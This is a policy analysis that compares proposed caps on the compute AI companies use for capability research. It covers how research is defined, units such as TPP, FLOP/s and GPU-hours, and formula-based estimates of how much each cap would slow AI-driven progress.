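In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a maximum instead, in a plan that also appeared on the AI Futures Project's blog. Companies would first disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The companies would then move compute away from capability research until that research used no more than a set share. Dean and Larsen's main estimate uses a 15% cap, which they expect to provide roughly a year to negotiate something more durable.

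Unlike the AI Futures Project's minimums, the cap would let the company divide the rest of its compute among customers, safety research and other uses as it chose. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips could use the equivalent of 15,000 for capability research, compared with 5,000 under the August proposal.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an example company, whose compute looks like this before and after a fairly strict reallocation:

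| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The reallocation cuts capability research by 70% and gives customers 2.7 times as much compute. Compute for safeguard classifiers grows by about the same factor, since there is more customer traffic to check. Dean and Larsen's totals for capabilities are slightly higher, at 66% and 20%, apparently because they include customer traffic that the company later uses for training. The company would still exceed a 15% cap after the change.

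Some proposals restrict which models may do research rather than how much compute research may use. Under a deployment lag, a company could automate its research only with models of at least a certain age, perhaps nine months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge share caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more of its effect later.

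Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a very short lag. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this promise badly inadequate. The promise also does not cap compute, because older models could use as much research compute as before during those two weeks.

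### What counts as research?

A cap on research compute, whether on the total or on its share of a company's compute, requires someone to decide which of the company's work is research. felipecalerof's test counts compute or spending that the company controls and that benefits its research. Dean and Larsen would count compute with any positive effect on capabilities. The AI Futures Project avoids defining research by counting everything that doesn't qualify as serving customers or published safety work.

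The table below applies these rules to the hardest cases. If a proposal does not mention a case, the entry follows from the proposal's general rule.

| Activity | felipecalerof | AI Futures Project | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Falls in the remaining 5%; companies may not buy AI-generated data | Counts |
| Customer logs later used for training | Count if they benefit research | Companies may not train on them | Count, even if paraphrased first |
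| Internal coding agents | Count if they benefit research | Fall in the remaining 5%, unless they do published safety work | Count if they help improve capabilities |
| Evaluations | Count if they benefit research | Fall in the remaining 5%, unless published as safety work | Depends on their effect on capabilities |
| Safety work that also improves capabilities | Counts | Counts as safety if published | Counts |

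Synthetic data is material that one model generates for training another, such as worked solutions to mathematical problems. Generating it is technically the same as answering a customer's question, and only its later use makes it research. A rule that counted only training runs would therefore encourage companies to shift work into data generation. If companies paid outsiders to generate the data, felipecalerof would count the spending, while the AI Futures Project would ban such purchases. Dean and Larsen consider outside compute one of the most worrying ways around their cap, and want companies to state in each disclosure that they are not using it.

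Customer logs cause a timing problem. A company might answer a question in July and decide in October to train on the conversation. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure about every two weeks, so by October the company would already have reported the compute used for the answer as customer service. It would have to correct the old report or count that compute in October. A ban on training with customer data would be simpler, but it would stop companies from using real conversations to correct their models' mistakes.

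Internal coding agents may be the largest of these cases, now that AI writes most of the code at some companies. The same agent might fix a billing page and then speed up a training program. Dean and Larsen would classify each job by its purpose, which requires someone to inspect the work. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, nobody would have to inspect it, but work on the billing page would compete with experiments for the same 5% of compute.

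Evaluations test what a model can do. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work by most definitions, but testing which training method worked best is capability research. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference, including evaluations, by its effect on capabilities, so the same test could be classified either way depending on who uses the result.

The proposals differ most on safety work that also improves capabilities. Better methods for supervising a model, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capability research. If the AI Futures Project is right that most research is a mixture, Dean and Larsen's rule would put much of today's safety research under the 15% cap, where it would probably lose out to work that earns the company more. The AI Futures Project's rule protects mixed work as long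 as the company publishes it, but publication would also give every competitor any gains in capability. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed safety share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

Dean and Larsen's definition of capability research is slightly inconsistent. They first say it includes work with any positive effect on capabilities, which, read literally, would cover almost everything an AI company does. But their category for other research allows minimal effects. They admit that they have no precise definition and argue that the exact one matters little, as long as companies can't use the exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

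### Why limit research and not hardware?

The strongest argument for a usage cap is that it restricts the work that worries supporters of pacing without restricting other work. In Dean and Larsen's example, research falls by 70% while customers get more service than before. To cut research as much with a holding cap, a regulator would have to take away about 70% of the company's chips, assuming the company still divided its compute the same way. Customers would also lose 70% of their compute, or more if the company prioritized its research.

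Sparing customers also makes a cap easier for companies to accept. They can keep earning money from the chips they have bought, so a usage cap threatens their investors less than a limit on hardware would. Westover and Sheffield argue that outside access should also be protected because it spreads both the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do beyond the companies that build it. A drawback is that revenue pays for more chips, and if the cap is a percentage, a company with more chips is allowed to do more research.

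### Can anyone judge the boundary?

The main objection to usage caps is that they invite disputes over which projects count as AI research, which a holding cap avoids. A company's managers could exploit this without lying. With thousands of projects near the boundary, they could choose the more favourable description for each one and gradually move a large amount of research outside the cap.

Westover and Sheffield reply that a fuzzy definition can be good enough. Restricting the activities it covers has to slow progress, even when companies relabel their work. Experts should also be able to agree on how it classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how useful that activity is. Westover and Sheffield also think auditors could mostly ignore activities that use very little compute and concentrate on the large projects.

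Dean and Larsen would add some public scrutiny by having each disclosure describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. Outside researchers could then see how the company was classifying projects and object to any mistakes. That would make gradual relabelling riskier, although a short public description might not reveal much about a project's value to research.

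These replies are fairly convincing as a defence against relabelling, but they place much of the burden on safety research. A more cautious definition counts more safety work as capability work, which Westover and Sheffield accept. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both. Without either exemption, nearly everything a company does internally would count towards the cap, and a 30% cap on research would be almost the same as requiring at least 70% of compute to go to customers. Auditors would then mainly have to check which work was for outside customers, and companies would have little room for their own safety research.

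## In what unit should the limit be written?

The unit of a cap can matter as much as the number, because developers hold different mixtures of chips. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is true of a data center full of identical chips. Anthropic's compute is harder to add up because it consists of Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium accounted for about half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025. To total such a mixture, someone first has to decide how many chips of one kind equal one chip of another.

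| Unit | What it measures | Data it needs | What it leaves out at a single moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Devices held | Inventories or sales records | The speed of each chip |
| H100-equivalents | Combined rated speed | An inventory by model and a conversion ratio | Memory, connections between chips, actual use |
| FLOP/s | Rated speed at a stated precision | An inventory and specification sheets | The same, plus speed at other precisions |
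| Accelerator memory | How much model and data the chips can hold | An inventory and specification sheets | The speed of the arithmetic |
| Megawatts | Electricity the equipment can draw | Grid connections, meters, building plans | How much computation each watt provides |
| FLOP performed | Arithmetic done over a period | Records of every job's operations | Time chips spend moving data |
| GPU-hours | Time for which jobs occupy chips | Logs from the software that assigns jobs | How much work gets done in each hour |
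| Dollars | Spending on chips or rental | Contracts and accounts | Differences in price between buyers |
| Percentage of the fleet | How a developer divides its compute | The activity's usage and the total, both in another unit | The size of the fleet |

### Chips, megawatts and dollars

Counting chips takes the least calculation, and one American rule already does it. Since January 2026, a company may export to China at most half as many chips of a given model as are sold for use in the United States. The rule compares sales of a single model, so it requires no conversion between models. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the rule allows about 900,000 H200-equivalents (the H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory).

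A limit on the number of chips in a developer's whole fleet would be crude, because it would count an old chip and a new one alike. The word "chip" is also ambiguous. Cerebras sells a processor that connects dozens of pieces of silicon on a single wafer, and a simple count would treat it as one chip. Companies rarely disclose exact sales numbers, so outsiders such as Epoch AI have to infer most chip sales from revenue, though a regulator could demand the numbers.

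The number of chips a limit in megawatts allows depends on which equipment counts. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. In Epoch AI's data, that rises to 1,275 watts with its share of the server, and to about 1,450 with networking and other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses added another 14% at specialised AI data centres in 2023, according to Epoch AI, which brings the total to about 1,650. A limit of 100 megawatts could therefore allow 143,000 H100s or only 60,000. Similarly, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 if the 1.9 gigawatts it disclosed means the power of its computing equipment, but just over one million if it means the power of whole buildings.

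Spending is easy to find in a company's accounts but is a poor measure of its hardware. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had roughly three-quarters as much power capacity at year-end. A cap at half of OpenAI's level would have restricted Anthropic if written in megawatts but not if written in dollars. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the spending figure covers the whole year and the power figure only the end of it. The power figure is also a rival's estimate. But Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper.

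Companies that design their own chips would gain most from a cap set in dollars. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's newer GB300. Much of Google's advantage comes from paying roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

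### Precision and total processing performance

A chip's FLOP/s has no fixed value until someone states the precision of the arithmetic. Computers can store each number in a model with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact and usually faster. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit, so a developer can double its stated FLOP/s without buying a chip by switching from the 16-bit figure to the 8-bit one.

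Manufacturers' headline figures widen the gap. *AI Hardware*, a reference site, lists Nvidia's B200 at 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and counts operations the chip can skip when enough of the numbers are zeros. Without this shortcut, called sparsity, the speed is about 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 2.5 × 10^15 in 16-bit, which is one eighth of the headline figure.

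Aguirre's essay seems to mix precisions in this way. It equates its permission threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, which fits the H100's 16-bit speed, and with about 100 B200s, which fits the B200's 4-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100 B200s would reach only a quarter of the threshold.

American export controls deal with precision through a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

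TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula includes a 2 because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same, and a manufacturer can't lower it by quoting the chip's speed at another precision. For a whole shipment, exporters are to add up the TPP of every chip, according to the export regulations reproduced on CustomsMobile.

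Regulators have had to change units before. Until 2006 the United States controlled computers by their "composite theoretical performance". The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) criticised this measure for failing to distinguish cheap commodity machines from specialised supercomputers. The replacement, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it, counts only arithmetic of 64 bits or more. That suited the supercomputers of the time, but it leaves out nearly all the arithmetic that AI chips now do.

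Rules that count the speed of connections between chips have caused trouble too. The first AI chip controls, in 2022, applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and could still be sold in China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, October 2023) replaced those criteria with simpler ones. It controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they pack enough performance into a small area. IFP, an American think tank, describes the H100 and H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, which is true of the 1,600 threshold. They are about three times over the 4,800 one.

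In January 2026, a further rule relaxed the treatment of some exports to China, including the H200, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The rule offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 is below both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth well under the maximum, although Compute Law Blog places it above them. The rule limits bandwidth as well as TPP because a chip with a modest TPP can still be very good at running models.

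TPP is only one of the measures used to define an H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed or TPP, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed. The methods agree for the H100 and B200, but Nvidia's GB300 runs 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit, instead of the usual twice. It counts as about 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by its highest TPP. A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore allow about 40,000 GB300s if measured by 8-bit speed, but 26,000 if measured by highest TPP.

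Precision also affects limits on FLOP performed. If a regulator counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, a developer could do twice as many operations under the same limit by switching to 8-bit training. Scher and colleagues would count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Under this rule, operations below 16 bits count in full and 32-bit operations count double.

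### What rated speed leaves out

Chips run below their rated speed, and by widely varying amounts. According to Shafiq and Biewer's *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* (2026), they usually achieve 35–50% of it on well-optimised work and can achieve as little as 10–20% on less optimised work. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. A cap on rated speed would therefore treat two developers with the same chips as equal, even though one could perform several times as much computation as the other.

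The gap is especially large when a model generates text. The model produces a piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory. The speed of that reading, called memory bandwidth, often limits the chip more than its arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under the export controls, has about 15% of the H100's rated speed, yet IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H20 is 20% faster at inference. A developer could hold more than six H20s for every H100-equivalent in its allowance, and each would run models faster than an H100.

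The choice of unit matters for a cap on AI-driven research because AI agents work by generating text. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year when measured in 8-bit speed, but 4.6 times when measured by how much agent work the chips could run. A limit written in 8-bit FLOP/s would have missed much of the growth in the capacity to run automated researchers.

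Measuring memory bandwidth as well helps only for chips of familiar design. Groq's chips have no separate high-bandwidth memory. They keep data on the processor itself and read it at 150 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for a B200. A rule that counted only conventional memory would record their bandwidth as zero. Shafiq and Biewer argue that even operations aren't comparable across designs, since some chips do more work per operation than a GPU does. They would track each type of chip separately instead of seeking a universal unit. That is sensible for forecasting, but a cap on a mixed fleet still requires a single total.

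Scher and colleagues use memory as a second limit alongside speed. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of their definitions, required monitoring based on speed alone, for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The later draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Speed alone would let someone keep 16 H200s outside a monitored facility, but the memory limit allows only nine. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between servers faster than 25 gigabits a second. Scher and colleagues still regard speed as the more important measure. They added memory to make it harder to train a large model secretly by spreading the work over many small clusters.

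Regulators could also convert different chips into a common unit based on their performance in tests. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a public benchmark that measures how fast different chips run models, including on long coding tasks like those of an AI agent. The results reflect the combined effect of memory, connections and software. But a software update can change them overnight, so a developer could exceed the cap without buying more chips. Each chip would also need separate conversion ratios for training and inference.

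### Two fleets with the same power

Suppose two developers each have 100 megawatts of computing equipment, one with H100s and the other with GB200s, a later Nvidia product built from B200 chips. Dividing that power by Epoch AI's figures of 1,453 watts for each H100 and 2,090 for each B200 in a GB200 system gives the number of chips. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, and *AI Hardware* lists 192 for the B200. Epoch AI's price data for 2025 imply costs of about $26,000 for an H100 and $37,000 for a GB200 chip. The caps in the table are invented, and the FLOP row assumes that both fleets run at 40% of their 16-bit speed all year.

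| Unit | H100 fleet | GB200 fleet | Cap | Fleet over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 68,800 | 47,800 | 60,000 | H100 |
| H100-equivalents | 68,800 | 121,000 | 100,000 | GB200 |
| FLOP/s, 16-bit | 6.8 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10^20 | GB200 |
| FLOP/s, 8-bit | 1.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 10^20 | Both |
| Memory, petabytes | 5.5 | 9.2 | 8 | GB200 |
| Megawatts | 100 | 100 | 90 | Both |
| FLOP in a year | 8.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10^27 | GB200 |
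| GPU-hours in a year | 603 million | 419 million | 500 million | H100 |
| Cost of chips | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion | Both |

The GB200 fleet is about 76% faster than the H100 fleet, but a cap on chips or GPU-hours would restrict only the H100 fleet. A cap in megawatts or dollars would apply equally to both fleets, because the newer chips happened to improve performance per watt and per dollar by the same amount. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would restrict one fleet or both, depending on the numerical precision used to count FLOP/s, which the regulator might not have specified.

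Replacing the H100s with H200s would change only two of these results, memory and cost. The H200 has the same rated speed and power as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory. The older fleet would then hold 9.7 petabytes, more than the GB200 fleet, and would exceed the memory cap without gaining any FLOP/s. It would also cost more.

The choice of unit also matters for a share cap. If one company owned both fleets and gave all its GB200s to research and all its H100s to customers, research would use 41% of its chips, 50% of its power and 64% of its H100-equivalents. The company would meet a 45% cap on research's share if the cap counted chips, but exceed it if the cap counted power or H100-equivalents.

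### Counting everything behind a model's output

A limit on FLOP needs a rule for where to start counting. The usual training figures leave out computation that other models did for the model being trained. Aguirre sets out a much wider count in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*.

The method starts from one output of a model and works backwards. It includes every computation whose result could have changed that output, such as training, data preparation, and the work of any other model that supplied data. Aguirre calls this set the compute causal graph. Tracing stops where a human has made a significant change to the input. Training compute is the total compute that went into the model, and output compute also includes the compute used to produce the output.

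The usual method and Aguirre's give different totals for distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers. Suppose training the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, generating the answers took 10^25, and training the small model on them took another 10^25. The usual method would count only the last 10^25 FLOP toward the small model. Aguirre's would count the sum of all three, 5.2 × 10^26, which is more than half the proposed limit of 10^27. Without such a rule, a developer could put most of the computation into a large model and report only the small one distilled from it. Aguirre's method also adds the original model's total to the count for a fine-tuned model.

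The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to a third quantity, the inference compute rate. This rate is the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. For a model running steadily, it roughly equals the speed of the cluster the model runs on.

The method suits a limit on each model better than a limit on a company's yearly research. If ten models were distilled from the same parent, each model's total would include all the parent's training compute, so adding the totals would count that compute ten times. Aguirre would also leave out trial models that humans judged and discarded, and much of a laboratory's research compute goes into such trials. This exclusion no longer clearly applies when AI agents, rather than humans, compare the trials and decide what to keep. A literal reading could then count thousands of experiments toward one model's total. A regulator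 would need records of how each experiment influenced the next, which would be far harder to reconstruct than the compute used in a training run.

### FLOP or GPU-hours?

The main disagreement about a cap on research is whether to count operations or time. felipecalerof would add up the FLOP of all research activities, because companies could game a limit on spending or accelerator-hours, and such a limit would affect them unevenly. Dean and Larsen would have companies log each job's GPU-hours and chip type, then convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. In their blog version, they call the result "quality-adjusted GPU-hours".

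felipecalerof's objection is strong against unadjusted hours. Take a cap of 300 million GPU-hours a year. A developer using H100s at 30% of their 16-bit speed could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it moved to GB200s and reached 40%, it could perform 1.1 × 10^27, more than three times as much, in the same number of hours. Dean and Larsen's adjustment removes the gain from faster chips, but the developer would still get a third more computation from using each chip better. A cap on FLOP would prevent that as well.

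A limit in FLOP would favor AI agents over training jobs. A training job might achieve 40% of a chip's peak speed and an agent writing code only 10%, so in an hour on the same chip, the agent would use a quarter as much of the FLOP allowance. A company could respond by running more agents and fewer large experiments, which is a poor result for a policy meant to slow AI-driven research. A limit in GPU-hours would count both jobs equally, since each occupies the chip for the full hour.

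Time is also easier to record than operations. The software that assigns jobs to chips must already track which chips each job occupies and for how long. To count operations, the company would need reliable hardware counters or a calculation based on each model's size and data, and that calculation would be tedious for thousands of small experiments with unusual code. Hours must also add up to a fixed total. A fleet of 68,800 chips has 603 million GPU-hours in a year to divide among its uses. FLOP has no equivalent total, because the number of operations depends on how efficiently each job runs.

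The better unit therefore depends on the cap. FLOP suits a limit on one large training run, where the calculation is fairly simple and the rule is meant to limit the amount of computation. For a share cap, adjusted GPU-hours seem better because they cover every use of the fleet and count the chips that agents occupy. The choice is less clear for a yearly absolute cap, which felipecalerof's proposal describes as a yearly amount but plots in FLOP/s. A yearly total would let a company save its allowance for one intense month, while a limit on the rate at every moment would not.

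A regulator could use adjusted hours to enforce an absolute cap by assuming that every chip runs at full speed. One H100-equivalent can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would become 140 million H100-equivalent hours. A company could not exceed the cap in 16-bit arithmetic, however efficiently it used its chips. But at a more realistic 40% of full speed, it could perform only 2 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours. The regulator would have to either accept a stricter limit than it intended or allow more hours, which would let a company exceed the cap if it ran its chips closer to full speed.

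Either way, the conversion ratios need as much scrutiny as the logs. A company that did its research on GB200s and served customers on H100s could lower its reported research share by giving the GB200 too little weight. In the example above, a weight of 2.5 puts research at 64% of the total, and a weight of 1.5 puts it at 51%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their ratios with each disclosure, which would let outsiders challenge the ratios. It would be safer for the regulator to set one table of ratios for all companies before a cap took effect.

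## How much would each cap slow AI-driven research?

If a cap removes three quarters of a developer's research compute, its research will probably slow by less than three quarters. The developer still has its staff, and it can drop its least promising experiments first. The size of the slowdown depends on how much a shortage of compute already limits research, which nobody has measured well.

### A formula for research speed

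Much of the public arithmetic on this question uses a formula, or a close relative of it, that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research speed here means the rate of software progress, which includes better algorithms but not larger training runs. Labour measures how much AI speeds up the company's employees. A value of 2 means AI helps the company as much as if everybody worked twice as fast. Greenblatt considers that much more useful than doubling the staff.

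According to the formula, doubling labour alone makes research 46% faster, and doubling compute alone makes it 37% faster. Cuts in compute therefore have a weak effect at first. A regulator would have to remove about 79% of compute to halve research speed without changing labour.

The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that employees working X times as fast, with X times the compute, would make progress X times as fast. Greenblatt chose the split between 0.55 and 0.45 by judgement rather than measurement. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold. Greenblatt did not discuss cutting an input, as a cap would.

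A researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* This suggests a larger role for compute, with an exponent near 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. But the guess was about the whole programme, and more compute would also let the team train larger models, so the exponent for software alone is probably lower.

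### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic's recent progress offers a rough test of these ideas. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

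The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's attribution of 80% of the acceleration to AI is also tentative. The public can't check it because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

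METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli replies that METR's claim leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Anthropic had reason to increase as its researchers became more productive. If labour and research compute both grow K-fold, research speed in Greenblatt's formula rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and AI directly accounts for only 55% of the gain on a log scale.

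According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, Tadepalli applies the 55–45 split to METR's 80%. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional research compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

Those figures depend on three assumptions. The first is that each additional unit of compute costs Anthropic as much as the last, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. To get more compute, a company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and either can become more expensive. But AI would get 80% of the credit it shares with compute only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

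Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic adjusted its compute quickly. For AI to be credited with the same 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. The last assumption is about the values of the exponents. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI estimates in which staff cost less than research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55, so compute should get more of the credit.

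METR and Tadepalli may disagree less about the facts than about how much of the speedup to credit to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR credited AI with the effect of the additional compute because the compute was only worth having once AI could use it. This distinction matters little to how much a cap would slow research. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and their compute also doubles, research goes twice as fast, but it goes only 1.46 times as fast if a cap holds their compute at its old level.

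In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the project, drew a different conclusion from the same assessment. Cotra estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress requires software progress to go two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter about equally and AI raises only labour, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

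If research compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli argues, labour would need to speed up by a factor of only two to three. A public figure for the growth of Anthropic's research compute would help decide between the two accounts, but there isn't one. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through.

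Greenblatt's own forecasts were too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that AI had sped up Anthropic's labour by about 1.55 times when the company described its Mythos Preview model. The forecasts may have been too low because AI helped more than Greenblatt thought, because Anthropic added more research compute, or because the formula is wrong.

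### One developer under different caps

This example illustrates how the caps differ over time, but it is not a forecast. As in Dean and Larsen's example, research uses 66% of the developer's fleet and another 7% is idle. The developer's labour stays fixed, and its research speed starts at 1. The formula covers compute for experiments, so applying it to all research compute assumes that experiments and training runs grow or shrink together.

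Without a limit, the fleet quadruples every year. This figure comes from Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and it measures spending, which is only a proxy for the size of the fleet. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A 15% share cap cuts research compute from 66% of the fleet to 15%. That is 0.23 of its starting level, so research runs at 0.23^0.45, or 0.51, of its original speed. After a year the fleet is four times as large, so 15% of it equals 60% of the original fleet. Research then has 60/66 of its original compute and runs at 0.96 of its original speed. The absolute cap in the table is fixed at 15% of the starting fleet. The last column gives total software progress over both years, in years of progress at the starting speed.

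| Rule | Speed at the start | After one year | After two years | Total progress in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 1.87 | 3.48 | 4.0 |
| 15% share cap | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| Frozen fleet, divided as before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Frozen fleet, all working compute moved to research | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.3 |
| Absolute cap | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.0 |

The share cap slows research far more than the frozen fleet at first. After about 13 months, 15% of the growing fleet equals 66% of the original one, and from then on the frozen fleet slows research more. That change comes at about 16 months if the developer with the frozen fleet stops serving customers and moves all its working compute to research. If the frozen fleet keeps its original division of compute, the two caps allow almost the same amount of progress over the full two years, though more of it comes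 in the second year under the share cap.

A share cap can also be seen as a delay. Once it has been in force for 13 months, the capped developer always has the research compute that it would have had 13 months earlier without the cap. In this example, the progress lost never exceeds 13 months, however long the cap lasts. Because the fleet doubles every six months, each halving of the cap, such as from 15% to 7.5%, adds only six months to the delay.

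These dates depend on how fast the fleet grows, not on the exponents. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, and at that rate the 13 months would become 16. If a second rule limited the fleet to one doubling a year, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the 13 months would become 26. Research under the share cap would then run at 0.70 of its original speed after a year instead of 0.96. A share cap therefore slows research much more when combined with a limit on hardware growth.

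The exponents do affect how much the cap slows research before then. The 15% cap reduces speed at the start to 0.64 with a compute exponent of 0.3 and to 0.35 with an exponent of 0.7. Because of the same uncertainty, the uncapped developer's speed after two years could be anywhere from 2.3 to 7.0.

The table also leaves out that improvements get harder to find. Cotra points out that a company needs ever more labour and compute to keep progress at a constant rate. Research would therefore slow over time under a frozen fleet or an absolute cap, unless AI kept making the staff more productive.

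### Larger training runs

Software accounts for only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to algorithms and a third to the growth of training runs, though this split is also a judgement. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could accelerate its own development, told Anthropic's staff in a 2023 talk that software had driven about half of recent progress.

A frozen fleet looks more restrictive when the estimate includes training runs, which stop growing if the developer keeps dividing its fleet in the same way. With Greenblatt's weights, overall progress immediately falls to about 67% of its earlier rate, even though software research continues at full speed.

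Under the share cap, the largest training run the developer can do initially shrinks by 77%, assuming that training keeps the same share of research compute. Its runs then grow fourfold a year, as before. Overall progress resumes at about 0.68 of the original rate and reaches 0.97 after a year and 1.53 after two. Under the absolute cap, the initial loss is the same but the developer's training runs never recover, so progress stays at about 0.34 of the original rate.

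A developer could reduce any of these effects by choosing what to cut. For example, it might delay its next large training run and use that compute for experiments, which would keep software research going for a while.

### When the researchers are AI systems

The example's least realistic assumption is that labour is fixed, because AI agents run on the capped chips too. If agents did all the work and twice as many agents did twice as much, a 15% cap would cut both inputs to 0.23 of their starting level. Research speed would also fall to 0.23 of its starting level, instead of 0.51.

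In practice the cut would probably be smaller, because human staff would remain and more agents are not as useful as faster ones. If, for example, labour rose only with the square root of the number of agents, research speed under the cap would be about 0.34. The developer would presumably also stop its least useful agents first.

Fleet growth matters more in this case too. With agents doing all the work and no such losses, the speed under the share cap would rise from 0.23 to 0.91 after one year and 3.6 after two. Without a cap, it would reach 4 after one year and 16 after two. The frozen fleet still becomes the tighter limit after 13 to 16 months, because that timing depends only on research compute.

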